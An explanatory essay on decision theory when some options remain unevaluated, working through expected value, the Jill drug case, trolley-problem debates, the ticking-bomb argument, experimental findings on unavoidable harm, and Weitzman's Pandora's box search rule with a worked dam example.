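# Choosing among many uncertain options when some have not been evaluated

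## The parts of a decision and what it means for an option to be unevaluated

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among their options, and of how they would choose if they were rational. It took its modern form in the middle of the twentieth century. Hansson points out in *Decision Theory* (1994) that most of the people who work on it call themselves economists, statisticians, psychologists, political scientists or philosophers rather than decision theorists. Decision theorists take the aim of a decision as given. A general who wants to win a war can ask a decision theorist how to go about it, but whether to fight the war is a question for ethics or politics. Moral philosophers and lawyers consider the same choices, but ask whether the person who made one can justify it to the people it hurt.

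Textbook problems in these fields usually list a few options and state the outcome of each. In the trolley problem, for example, turning a runaway trolley kills one person and leaving it alone kills five. Someone making a real decision has typically examined two or three options closely, knows of a dozen more, and has failed to think of others. The options she hasn't examined matter most when the best of those she has examined would harm somebody.

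### Options, outcomes and expected value

An option is something the agent can do now, including waiting, investigating further or doing nothing. Its result depends partly on things outside the agent's control, which decision theorists sort into "states of nature". An outcome is what one option leads to in one state. Hansson's example is whether to take an umbrella. If you take it, you stay dry and carry a heavier suitcase whatever the weather, which he values at 15. If you leave it, you get soaked if it rains (valued at 0) and stay dry with a light suitcase if it doesn't (18).

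The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability:

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If the chance of rain is 0.1, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is more than the 15 from taking it. If the chance is 0.5, the expected value of leaving it falls to 9, so taking it is better. The two options are equal when the chance of rain is one in six. This assumes that you know the probabilities, a situation that decision theorists call risk. Hansson reserves "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and "ignorance" for no knowledge of them.

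The usual argument for choosing by expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. Suppose that compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, chance evens out, so about a hundred more people a year will survive. Hansson accepts this argument for seat belts but denies that it carries over to one-off choices. For example, a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people has a lower expected number of deaths (0.05) than a 0.1 chance of killing one person (0.1), but nobody can say beforehand which of the two will kill fewer.

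Another defence relies on axioms rather than repetition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists several conditions that seem reasonable for any account of which options are permissible. One is the sure-thing principle: if you ought to choose A supposing that an event you cannot influence happens, and also supposing that it doesn't, then you ought to choose A. Mathematicians have proved that if permissibility meets a full set of such conditions, then the permissible options are exactly those that maximise the expectation of some "utility" function. Most of the debate since has been about whether the conditions are as reasonable as they seem.

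Harm enters the sum as a negative value, or loss. When every option is bad, it is easier to drop the minus signs and choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Calculating this way doesn't commit anyone to the view that only consequences matter. On the encyclopedia's account, a utility can represent the strength of the reasons to bring about an outcome, and the "outcome" can include the act itself and the motives behind it. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can therefore assign utilities that reflect this, at least up to a point.

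### Jill and the three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published an example that has become standard. Jill, a doctor, is choosing among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

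The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a value of 90 to a partial cure, 100 to a full cure and −100 to John's death. If drug A is certain to produce a partial cure, its expected value is 90. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so Jill ought to prescribe A. She would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B was the cure for B's expected value to exceed 90.

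Jill's case shows why picking the option most likely to be best, a natural rule for choosing under uncertainty, can fail. The rule ignores how much worse than the best an option might turn out to be. Jill knows for certain that either B or C is the best drug for John, so the rule excludes A. She would have to pick B or C, and John would have an even chance of dying from the treatment of a skin complaint.

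Jill's case also separates three judgements that usually agree, which philosophers call fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative. Suppose that B is in fact the cure. Relative to the facts, Jill ought to prescribe B, but relative to her evidence, she ought to prescribe A. Now suppose that a baseless hunch makes her quite sure that B is the cure. Relative to her beliefs, she ought to prescribe B, although her evidence still favours A. If she acts on the hunch and John gets well, we would still blame her, which is one of the encyclopedia's reasons for thinking that the facts alone cannot be the standard. Its other reason is that Jill cannot use the advice "prescribe whichever drug is the cure".

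Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* made these labels common, held that "wrong" has a separate sense for each. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* considers a simpler idea, that "wrong" has one sense, which we apply "given only" a particular set of facts. This idea fails for single facts. What a woman ought to do, given only that she made a promise, depends on whether she made it freely, so the question has no answer if we ignore every other fact. The objection has less force against a whole body of evidence like Jill's, which already includes a great deal about her circumstances. The disagreement is about what "wrong" means, and both sides accept that a person can do what turns out best and still deserve criticism for having done it.

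The evidence-relative judgement is the useful one for choices with unexamined options, though it needs some care. Jackson stipulates that Jill cannot find out which drug would kill the patient. If a pharmacist down the hall could tell her, her evidence about A, B and C would be the same, and A would still be the best of the three. But she would also have a fourth option, asking the pharmacist, and prescribing A immediately might no longer be what she ought to do.

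### Evaluated, unevaluated, unconsidered, unavailable

Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, estimates how many options a real Jill would have. A website listed at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and Jill could prescribe any of them, in large or small doses, alone or in combination. Feldman puts her alternatives at well over a million, which is if anything too low, since there are about 288 million possible pairs of drugs. He argues against the claim that expected value gives people a practical method for deciding what to do, because the method's first step is to list the alternatives and Jill could not finish the list.

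Feldman considers letting Jill list only the few hundred most salient options, but replies that she would have the same trouble listing each option's possible outcomes. This seems right as an objection to a method that demands complete lists. It leaves open what Jill should think about the options she left off, and to answer that, it helps to separate four conditions an option can be in.

An *evaluated* option is one whose benefits and harms the agent has assessed, even if its outcome is still uncertain. Drugs B and C are fully evaluated because Jill knows what each might do and how likely each outcome is, and she has no way of learning more.

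An *unevaluated option* is one that the agent knows of but has not assessed. For Jill, this might be a fourth drug that she remembers from a catalogue but has never read up on. She may have a rough idea of how such drugs tend to turn out, and she can learn more about this one by spending time on it.

An *unconsidered* option exists but has not occurred to the agent, so she cannot decide to look into it. She can only search in a general way. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefansson (2021) say that an agent cannot control which contingencies she is aware of at a given time, and that any growth in her awareness takes her by surprise.

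An *unavailable* option is one the agent cannot take, so strictly speaking it is not an option. It needs a name because people can be wrong about what they can do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and who would do better, by her own standards, with either B or C than with A. It would be odd to tell her to do B, which she cannot do, or to call her irrational for not doing C, which she doesn't know she can do. In the terms used here, B is unavailable and C is unconsidered. Schwarz's condition, which he calls Ability, is that something is an option for an agent only if some decision open to her would bring it about. A hiker at a fork in the path can decide to turn left or right, but no decision would make her fly, so it is not irrational for her to stay on the ground, however much she would like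 to fly.

*Options as mentalia* (2026) identifies options with an agent's mental representations of courses of behaviour that she takes to be feasible for herself. On this view, someone choosing a restaurant has as options only the restaurants that come to mind, not every restaurant in town. This accounts for two ways in which a disadvantaged background can narrow a person's choices. One person can picture becoming a doctor but dismisses it as not for someone like her, while another has never pictured it. The view is plausible as psychology, but it has an awkward result when used to judge harmful acts. An agent who never thinks of a gentler course would have no gentler option, so the less she thought, the less she would have to answer for. Defining options by what the agent can do, and treating what she has noticed as a separate matter, avoids this result.

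### What decision theorists leave out

Hansson calls a set of options closed if nobody can add to it, as in voting, and open if the agent can still discover or invent more, as in deciding how to spend the evening. He writes that open sets are very common in actual life, but that decision theorists assume closed ones because an open set does not generally allow a definitive solution. Helgeson (2018) makes the same complaint in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* about newer theories that don't use precise probabilities. These theories still start from a finished table of acts, states and consequences, so they assume that someone has already thought of every action worth considering.

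Filling in that table seems to take most of the effort in a decision. Hansson cites a study by Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt of 25 decision processes in organisations. In 21 of them, searching for options and designing new ones dominated both the diagnosis of the problem and the final selection. Hansson concedes that the final selection makes the process a decision, but thinks this is a poor excuse for neglecting the rest.

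Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty. The agent may not know what the options are, what consequences some of them have, whether she can rely on the experts and others who inform her, or how to settle the values at stake. Hansson illustrates the first kind with nuclear waste, since someone may discover the safest way to dispose of it the year after it is buried. His strategies for an incomplete list of options differ in whether the agent acts now and whether she keeps looking for more options. The four kinds of uncertainty can occur together. An unevaluated option often involves at least the second and third, since the agent doesn't know what it would do and may have to take someone's word for it.

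### The dam case

In an invented example, an engineer is in charge of a dam above a town. The reservoir is rising, and the dam may fail. Opening the spillway will save the town but will certainly destroy a hamlet below it, a loss of 10 units. If she does nothing, the expected loss is 40 units. Opening the spillway is therefore her fallback option, the best she has evaluated so far.

She also knows that she could release water further upstream, but nobody has assessed what that would do. Based on her general knowledge, there is a 0.3 chance that it would cost 2 and a 0.7 chance that it would cost 30. An assessment would cost 1 and show which is correct. The figures include all the harm an option does, wherever it occurs.

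| What the engineer can do | What she knows about it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the spillway | The hamlet is lost for certain | 10 |
| Do nothing | The dam may fail above the town | 40 |
| Release water upstream without assessing it | 0.3 chance of 2, 0.7 chance of 30 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 30 = 21.6 |
| Assess the upstream release, then choose | Costs 1, on top of the loss from whatever she then does | Depends on how she uses the result |

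On her present evidence, releasing water upstream is more than twice as bad as opening the spillway, but it may turn out to be five times better. So the first questions are whether she should pay for the assessment before she acts and, if there are other options after this one, how far she should keep looking.

The second is whether she can justify flooding the hamlet without examining the upstream release. The people in the hamlet might reasonably ask why she didn't check it. Under contraction consistency, one of the axioms in the encyclopedia's list, an act that is permissible on a long menu of options stays permissible on any shorter menu that includes it. The converse doesn't follow, so opening the spillway could be permissible when the only alternative is to do nothing, but impermissible once the upstream release is also an option.

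The third question is what she should do when she cannot tell whether an option will do harm, or even how likely it is to. This could happen if the assessment comes back inconclusive, or if nobody can put a figure like 0.3 on the probability of the upstream release to begin with.

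## What a stark dilemma settles in advance

A stark dilemma comes with a short, complete list of options and a known outcome for each. The most famous one comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill everyone on the track it enters. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless he punishes someone for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by causing one death, yet most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled by the idea of the judge framing someone.

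Foot's explanation was that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to help five others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, objected with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander is next to the switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody and only fails to save the five, so on Foot's account he may not turn the trolley, but Thomson thought he may. Yet a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients, and philosophers have argued about the difference ever since.

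### The four stipulations

Leaving the driver with only two options takes many details. In Thomson's version, the track runs through a valley with steep sides, so the five cannot get out of the way. The brakes fail, and the man on the side track cannot get clear in time either. Details like these guarantee that the list of options is complete, that each outcome is certain, that there is no time to look for anything better, and that there is nothing to learn. Foot makes fun of the practice with a story about potholers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of a cave. They have a stick of dynamite that could blast him out. Obviously they should sit down and wait until he grows thin, she writes, "but philosophers have arranged that floodwaters should be rising".

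Suppose the outcomes are uncertain. Foot points out that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. If he did, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the hanging failed, he would have to kill the man some other way. Uncertainty can also reverse the driver's choice. If each of the five has a probability p of escaping and the one man has no chance, going straight on kills 5(1 − p) people on average and turning kills one. These are equal when p is 0.8, so if p is higher, a driver who wants to minimise expected deaths should go straight on. Anyone who believes in a moral constraint against killing also has to say how likely a death must be before the constraint applies.

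Removing the stipulation that there is nothing to learn adds the option of finding out more before choosing. Thomson admits that the bystander runs a "moral risk", because the five might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who tied the one man to the track hoping that somebody would turn the trolley onto him. She sets this possibility aside because the driver runs the same risk. But if the bystander could telephone a signalman who knows who is on each track, he could check first, as Jill could if there were a pharmacist down the hall. Turning the trolley without calling might still have the best result, but the man on the side track would have a new complaint that nobody checked who was on the tracks.

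In the standard trolley case, there is no time to call for help. The driver must act now or not at all, so waiting is the same as letting the five die. With more time, waiting becomes a separate option. An agent can put off a harmful act, look for something better, and go back to the act if she finds nothing. In the dam case, the engineer can fall back on opening the spillway for as long as the dam holds. Unlike the trolley driver, she also has to justify her timing if she opens it early.

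The stipulation that the listed options are the only ones is the easiest to overlook, because the author of a case makes it just by listing no others. Without it, the driver knows that turning is better than going straight on, but not that turning is the best he can do. Whether turning is still permissible depends on his other options.

### When a third option appears

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) gives the example of killing a murderer to stop a murder. You may kill him if that is the only way to stop him, but not if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg. The killing is the same in both cases, but it is wrong in the second because of an option that the first description leaves out.

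Thomson used an added option to argue against her own earlier view. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she imagined a bystander who can throw a switch to the right, sending the trolley into one workman, or to the left, sending it into himself. He can also do nothing and let the five die. Thomson argued that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could bear the harm it involves himself, may not make another person bear it instead. Morality doesn't require the bystander to give up his life, so he may let the five die, but he may not kill the workman.

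Thomson then removed the left-hand track from the example. She thought that a bystander who wouldn't have sacrificed himself cannot decently force that sacrifice on the workman, and that one who would have sacrificed himself cannot assume that the workman is equally generous. She concluded that the original bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley after all.

Kamm doubts that one can argue from three options to two in this way, for the reason the murderer example brings out. The cases differ because you would take the option of shooting the murderer in the leg, whereas the bystander may decline to kill himself. But Kamm says that the mere presence of an option he would turn down might still make a difference. Choosing between himself and another person could oblige him to treat the two alike, perhaps by giving each an equal chance, and he would have no such obligation if he weren't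 on the tracks. In fact, she thinks he may turn the trolley onto the workman even when he could turn it onto himself. She compares this to putting a shield around the five that will deflect the trolley into somebody else, which she thinks you may do even if you would refuse to put up a shield that deflected it into you.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that Thomson's argument turns a fault of character into a prohibition. A bystander who wouldn't accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but he should still do it rather than let five people die. Shaver ranks the three acts from best to worst as turning the trolley onto oneself, turning it onto the workman, and doing nothing. It would be odd if a bystander who may decline the best act were then required to choose the worst. This seems persuasive to anyone who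 already accepts the ranking, but someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting die will rank doing nothing above killing the workman.

These disagreements matter for decision theory because they challenge its consistency conditions. Under contraction consistency, described earlier, removing options from a menu never makes a remaining permissible option impermissible. Under a companion condition, which the economist Amartya Sen called property beta, if two options are both permissible on a menu, then after more options are added, either both are still permissible or neither is. Together, the conditions require a single ranking, with ties allowed, in which the permissible options on any menu are always the highest ranked.

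Many people would say that the ordinary bystander may either turn the trolley or leave it alone. If they also accept Thomson's verdict about the three-option case, they break the second condition, because adding the left-hand track makes killing the workman impermissible but leaves doing nothing permissible, although both were permissible before. Thomson restores consistency by forbidding the bystander to kill the workman in either case, and Kamm by allowing it in both. But the murderer example suggests that the condition itself is wrong. If intervening is so dangerous that nobody has to do it, you may either kill the murderer or stay out of it. If you can also shoot him in the leg, it makes sense that you may still stay out of it but may no longer kill him.

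Contraction consistency is harder to give up, though some cases cast doubt on it too. Suppose that you may not push a man in front of a trolley to save five, even if it would only break his legs, but that you may turn the trolley onto a side track where it will kill him. If you can do either, pushing him looks permissible, because it spares him something worse that you were allowed to do. Removing the option of turning the trolley makes pushing him impermissible again, which violates contraction consistency. One can save the condition by treating "pushing a man who would otherwise have died" and "pushing a man who would otherwise have been unharmed" as different options. But then nobody can fully describe an option without knowing what the other options are.

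Survey evidence also suggests that people's verdicts depend on the options they have in mind. In *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, Di Nucci cites a study by Huebner and Hauser of the three-option case, in which 43 per cent of people would kill the workman, 38 per cent would kill themselves and 19 per cent would do nothing. Di Nucci argues that this supports Thomson because most people wouldn't kill the workman. The support is weak, since the people who chose to die would also turn the trolley, and only 19 per cent would let the five men die.

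Di Nucci's own experiments bear more directly on Thomson's argument. He showed people who were new to trolley cases the three-option version first and the ordinary version second. In the ordinary version, 61 per cent let the five die, whereas about 90 per cent of respondents to an earlier survey by Hauser had thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson, but acknowledges that others would say it only shows how unstable such intuitions are. On either reading, an option that was no longer available affected what people chose.

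### Fried's objection

Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues that philosophers have built their principles on the wrong cases. In trolley problems, everyone knows the consequences in advance. The agents are individuals rather than institutions, and the victims are identifiable people close by. The decision is a one-off, so readers don't ask what would happen if thousands of people followed the same principle. Outside crime, Fried says, virtually all the harm people do to each other comes from useful activities that carry some risk to people nobody can yet identify. She thinks principles drawn from trolley cases don't help with such risks.

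Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) shows why principles drawn from stark dilemmas are hard to extend to choices involving risk. Take the principle that nobody may seriously harm one person to give small benefits to many. Almost any activity, such as delivering groceries, will seriously hurt somebody if enough people do it for long enough. If the principle covers risks like these, it rules out almost all action. If it doesn't, something else has to determine which risks are acceptable. Fried thinks this can only be a principle that lets small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one, which is the kind of trade-off the original principle was meant to prevent.

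Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, rejects the distinction between imposing a risk and doing harm, arguing that they are the same conduct seen at different times. When a bus company adopts a faster timetable, it slightly increases the danger to each of many pedestrians. Ten years later, that same decision may have killed a particular pedestrian.

The closed menu of options in trolley cases could strengthen Fried's objection, though she doesn't list it among the features that make those cases unusual. She counts driving at 50 miles an hour and driving at 65 as different acts because they involve different levels of precaution. Counted this way, every risky activity has many safer and more expensive versions, and a regulator who approves one has usually examined only a few of the others.

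Some philosophers have tried to supply the missing principles. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, concedes that deontologists, who believe in duties and constraints that don't depend only on consequences, have been slow to deal with risk. He thinks that decision theory put them off because it looks like consequentialist reasoning, but that its central tenets needn't trouble them. Nelkin and Rickless (2023), in *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, ask why it is generally wrong to risk harming others, and argue that we shouldn't expect the wrong to grow in proportion to the risk. If they can say which risks are permissible without adding up burdens and benefits across people, they will have answered Fried, who doubts that anyone can.

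### Why philosophers close the list

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases against critics who say that automated vehicles will never meet such a dilemma. Keeling compares this objection to dismissing the ideal gas law because no gas is ideal. The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide, but it predicts fairly well how the pressure of a real gas changes with its temperature. Similarly, an idealised case can show that some property of an act matters morally. Some engineers hold that avoiding harm should be a vehicle's main safety goal. If harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would have to cut up his patient to save others, so something else must matter too.

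Other critics say that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers using the standard expected-value model. He says that trolley cases help to settle the values, and that there is no point in calculating expected value before deciding what is valuable.

This is a good answer to the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant. It is less effective against Fried, because it assumes that the wrongness of killing can be multiplied by a probability and added to the sum like any other value, which many believers in moral constraints deny. The comparison with gases can also be used against this answer, since the ideal gas law fails badly near the point where a gas turns to liquid. And Keeling's model begins with a given set of actions, so an agent cannot use it to find out whether the set leaves out something better.

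Kamm compares trolley cases to scientific experiments, which researchers design so that rival theories predict different results, so she would not regard the starkness of these cases as a defect. If killing one person and letting five die are the only options, a theory's defenders have to say which is permissible. Some people recommend spending less time on such cases and more on making sure that we always have other options in real life, but Kamm replies that this wouldn't help anyone choose between the theories. Foot set uncertainty aside for a similar reason. She wanted to know whether aiming at a death is worse than merely foreseeing it, which is hard to judge if the intended death is also the more certain one.

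The defence works best when philosophers use the cases in pairs. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem* (2023), describes the problem, as academics usually understand it, as a comparison of two examples in which the harms are the same but most people's verdicts differ. The driver and the surgeon both have a closed list of options and certain outcomes, so neither feature can make the surgeon's act worse. A verdict on a single case, such as "you may kill one to save five", is harder to apply elsewhere because it might depend on the stipulations, and in a real decision someone would have to show that they hold.

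### The ticking bomb

The best-known argument for allowing torture rests on a single stark dilemma. A terrorist has hidden a bomb that will soon kill many people. The police have caught him, and only torture will make him reveal its location before it explodes. Most people who accept this description find it hard to insist that the police must let the bomb go off.

The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in "Torture" (1978) that he could not deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he said that nothing follows for actual policy. In "Torture in Dreamland" (2006), he argued that the example misleads in two ways. It conveniently assumes that the police have the right man and that he will promptly tell the truth. It also leaves out the fact that torture doesn't stay rare and isolated, because governments that want competent torturers have to train and organise them.

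The example stipulates that the police have the right man, that he still knows where the bomb is, and that torture would get the truth out of him in time. Suppose instead that these have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which are invented figures. Torture then finds the bomb with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168, rather than 1.

A defender of torture can answer that a 0.168 chance of saving a thousand lives is still worth 168 lives on average, but this assumes that the police would otherwise do nothing. If there is time for only one method, and ordinary questioning has a 0.15 chance of finding the bomb, torture saves 18 more lives on average. If questioning has a 0.2 chance, torture saves 32 fewer. A bigger bomb doesn't change which method is better, because it multiplies the value of both equally. Most of the justification therefore comes from the stipulation that nothing else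 would work, which law and ethics both call the necessity condition. Of all the stipulations, this is the one that police with minutes to spare are least able to check.

### Choosing when every option harms

Leaving a harmless option off the list also seems to change how much harm people will accept. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, ran six experiments with 2,152 online participants. In the first, some people chose between farmland that would feed 100 families without damaging the rain forest and farmland that would feed 500 but destroy an acre of forest. Others chose between feeding 100 families at the cost of one acre and feeding 500 at the cost of two. In both versions, destroying one more acre feeds 400 more families. Someone who put a fixed value on each acre and each family would choose the same way in both, but far more people accepted the loss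 of the extra acre when they had to destroy at least one.

The next four experiments used the same design. The table gives the effect size φ, which ranges from 0 (the version made no difference) to 1 (the version completely determined the choice).

| The extra harm and what it bought | People | Accepted it when they could avoid all harm | Accepted it when both options did harm | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
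| One more acre of rain forest, to feed 400 more families | 380 | 46.1% | 78.4% | 0.33 |
| Ending life support for one more dying child, to fund cancer research | 371 | 28.6% | 69.9% | 0.41 |
| $1 more for the opposing party, to get $2 more for one's own | 331 | 35.1% | 67.5% | 0.32 |
| Half an inch more of ozone hole, to feed 3 million more children | 193 | 21.6% | 61.5% | 0.41 |
| Pushing one more person in front of a trolley, to save more of 11 others | 481 | 25.5% | 38.6% or 59.3% | 0.14 or 0.34 |

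The political donations were real, although a raffle decided whose choices the researchers would carry out. In the trolley experiment, Berman and Kupor varied how many more people the second death saved. When people could choose to push nobody, only a quarter would push one person to save three. When they had to choose between pushing one to save three and pushing two to save five, 38.6 per cent chose to push two, even though the second death saved only two more people, a worse exchange than the one most people had refused in the first version. When the second death saved three more, 59.3 per cent chose to push two.

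In the sixth experiment, 396 people made both kinds of choice. About three-quarters of them had said beforehand that cutting down rain-forest trees was unacceptable however great the benefits. Of these, 42 per cent would destroy an acre to get four more water-treatment plants when they could leave the forest alone, and 67.1 per cent would do so when they were going to lose an acre anyway. Among the rest, the figure rose from 68.4 to 74 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

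Berman and Kupor suggest that people who can't avoid breaking a principle want the violation to be "worth it", much as people spend more to justify money they have already lost. In the ozone experiment, participants who could avoid all harm said they had mainly wanted to do as little harm as possible. Those who couldn't avoid it put more weight on getting enough benefit in return.

The researchers wrote the lists of options in all six experiments, so the results don't directly show how people behave when they draw up their own. But someone who stops looking before she finds a harmless option faces the same kind of list as the participants whose options were all harmful. If she reacts as they did, then besides missing the harmless option, she will be more willing to choose the more harmful of the options she has found.

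## When to examine another option before choosing

Examining an option takes time or money, and often doesn't change what the agent does. She would never act if she examined every option first, but if she examined none, she might flood a hamlet that she could have spared. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out exactly when an agent should stop examining options in one kind of choice. Its model is simple enough to solve, but unlike a stark dilemma, it starts with most of the options unevaluated.

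### Weitzman's boxes

An agent whom Weitzman calls Pandora faces several closed boxes, which represent unevaluated options. Each contains a reward, and she knows how likely each possible reward is but not which one is inside. Opening a box, which represents evaluating an option, costs a known fee and reveals its reward but nothing about the other boxes. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops whenever she likes. She then keeps one reward, either the best she has found or a fallback she had from the start.

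Weitzman's example is a firm that wants a cheaper way to make some product. The "alpha" process would save it either 100 or 55, with equal probability, and costs 15 to develop. The "omega" process has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and a 0.8 chance of saving nothing, and costs 20. Alpha is cheaper to develop, better on average, better at worst and less variable. If the firm could develop only one process, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 on average after costs, against 28 for omega. (These figures leave out the interest that Weitzman charged for development time, as Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, also do.)

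But if the firm can develop one process and then decide about the other, it should start with omega. If it started with alpha, omega would still be worth trying whether alpha saved 100 or 55, so the firm would always pay both fees and end up with 75 on average. If it starts with omega, there is a 0.2 chance that it saves 240 and doesn't have to pay for alpha, which raises the average to 78.

To find the right order in general, suppose that Pandora's best reward so far is y, and that she is thinking of opening one more box, with fee c and unknown reward X, and then stopping. If X is more than y, she gains the difference. If it isn't, she still has y. Her average gain is E[max(X − y, 0)], where E stands for expected value, and opening the box is worthwhile if this exceeds c. The better her current reward, the less she can expect to gain, so there is a single value of y at which the gain exactly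 equals the fee. This is the box's reservation value, r:

c = E[max(X − r, 0)]

For alpha, only the reward of 100 can exceed r, so 0.5 × (100 − r) = 15 and r is 70. For omega, 0.2 × (240 − r) = 20 and r is 140. Weitzman proved that Pandora does best, on average, if she follows two rules:

- If she opens a box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- She should stop once her best reward is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

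Each box's reservation value depends only on that box's fee and rewards, so she can calculate the values one at a time. Adding more boxes doesn't change the values of the others.

*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. A student has offers from three schools and can attend a visit day at each to find out how well it suits him. Each visit reduces his payoff by 0.25 because of the time and effort it takes.

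| School | Possible values | Average value | Equation for r | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (25%), 2 (50%), 5 (25%) | 2.5 | 0.25 × (5 − r) = 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 0 (50%), 3 (50%) | 1.5 | 0.5 × (3 − r) = 0.25 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 (66.7%), 1.5 (28.3%), 10 (5%) | 0.925 | 0.05 × (10 − r) = 0.25 | 5 |

If he can only enrol at a school he has visited, he should visit C first, then A, then B. C is by far the worst school on average and will almost certainly disappoint him. But if it does, he loses only 0.25 and can still go elsewhere, and if the visit goes well, he can stop searching immediately. Weitzman concluded more generally that options with a small chance of a large payoff are good ones to investigate early, even if the agent is unlikely to choose them in the end.

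A more obvious method is to open whichever box would add most on average to the current best reward. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show with an example that this can go wrong. Pandora has 10 in hand and can open two boxes, each at a cost of 1. The first contains 14 with probability 0.5, the second contains 18 with probability 0.2, and each is otherwise empty. Opening only the first would add 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 on average, and opening only the second would add 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. But the second has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12, and starting with it gives 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first. So Pandora can decide whether to stop by looking one box ahead, but she may open the wrong box if she uses the same method to choose between them.

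### Why the rules are optimal

Weitzman's own proof compares two orders of opening boxes. He supposes that someone opens a box that doesn't have the highest reservation value, and shows that she would have done better to open the box that does and then follow the rules. He proves this first for one box and then for any number.

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) sets out a shorter argument that Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl found in 2016. It can be pictured with an investor who pays all of Pandora's fees. In return, the investor takes any excess of the reward she finally keeps over its box's reservation value. By the definition of r, the average excess in a box equals the fee for opening it. On average, the investor therefore breaks even if Pandora keeps every reward that has an excess, and loses money if she ever passes one up.

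Pandora can now open boxes for free, but her reward from each box is capped at its reservation value. Her average payoff is therefore at most the average of the highest capped reward. The investor's average profit is at most zero. Together they receive exactly what Pandora would have received without the deal, so no strategy can have a higher average payoff than the average of the highest capped reward.

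Weitzman's rules reach this limit. Because Pandora opens boxes in descending order of reservation value, a reward that exceeds its own box's reservation value also exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. She stops and keeps that reward, so the investor breaks even, and she always ends up with the best capped reward. In the firm's case, the capped rewards are 55 or 70 for alpha and 0 or 140 for omega, and the larger of the two averages 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, as before.

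### The dam case

The engineer faces losses, so the signs are reversed. The reservation value of the upstream release is the fallback loss r at which E[max(r − X, 0)] equals the cost of assessing the release. With a 0.3 chance of losing 2 and an assessment cost of 1, this gives 0.3 × (r − 2) = 1, so r is about 5.3. Her fallback, opening the spillway, loses 10, which is worse than 5.3, so she should assess the release first.

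If she does, there is a 0.3 chance that she learns it would lose only 2, and she releases the water. Otherwise she opens the spillway and loses 10. Her expected loss is

1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.6

compared with 10 if she opens the spillway immediately. On her present evidence the release itself has an expected loss of 21.6, so she would be wrong to use it, but she would also be wrong to ignore it. The assessment saves her 8 units with a probability of 0.3, so it is worth up to 2.4.

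She doesn't need to know the figure of 0.3 precisely, because an assessment that costs 1 is worth doing as long as the chance that the release would lose only 2 is above one in eight. She needs to know even less about how badly the release might go. If the bad outcome would lose 3,000 instead of 30, releasing the water blind would have an expected loss of about 2,100, but assessing it first would still have an expected loss of 8.6, because she would never release it after a bad report. People sometimes dismiss an unexamined option because it could be a disaster. That possibility is a good reason not to choose it blind, but not a reason to leave it unexamined, unless examining it is also dangerous.

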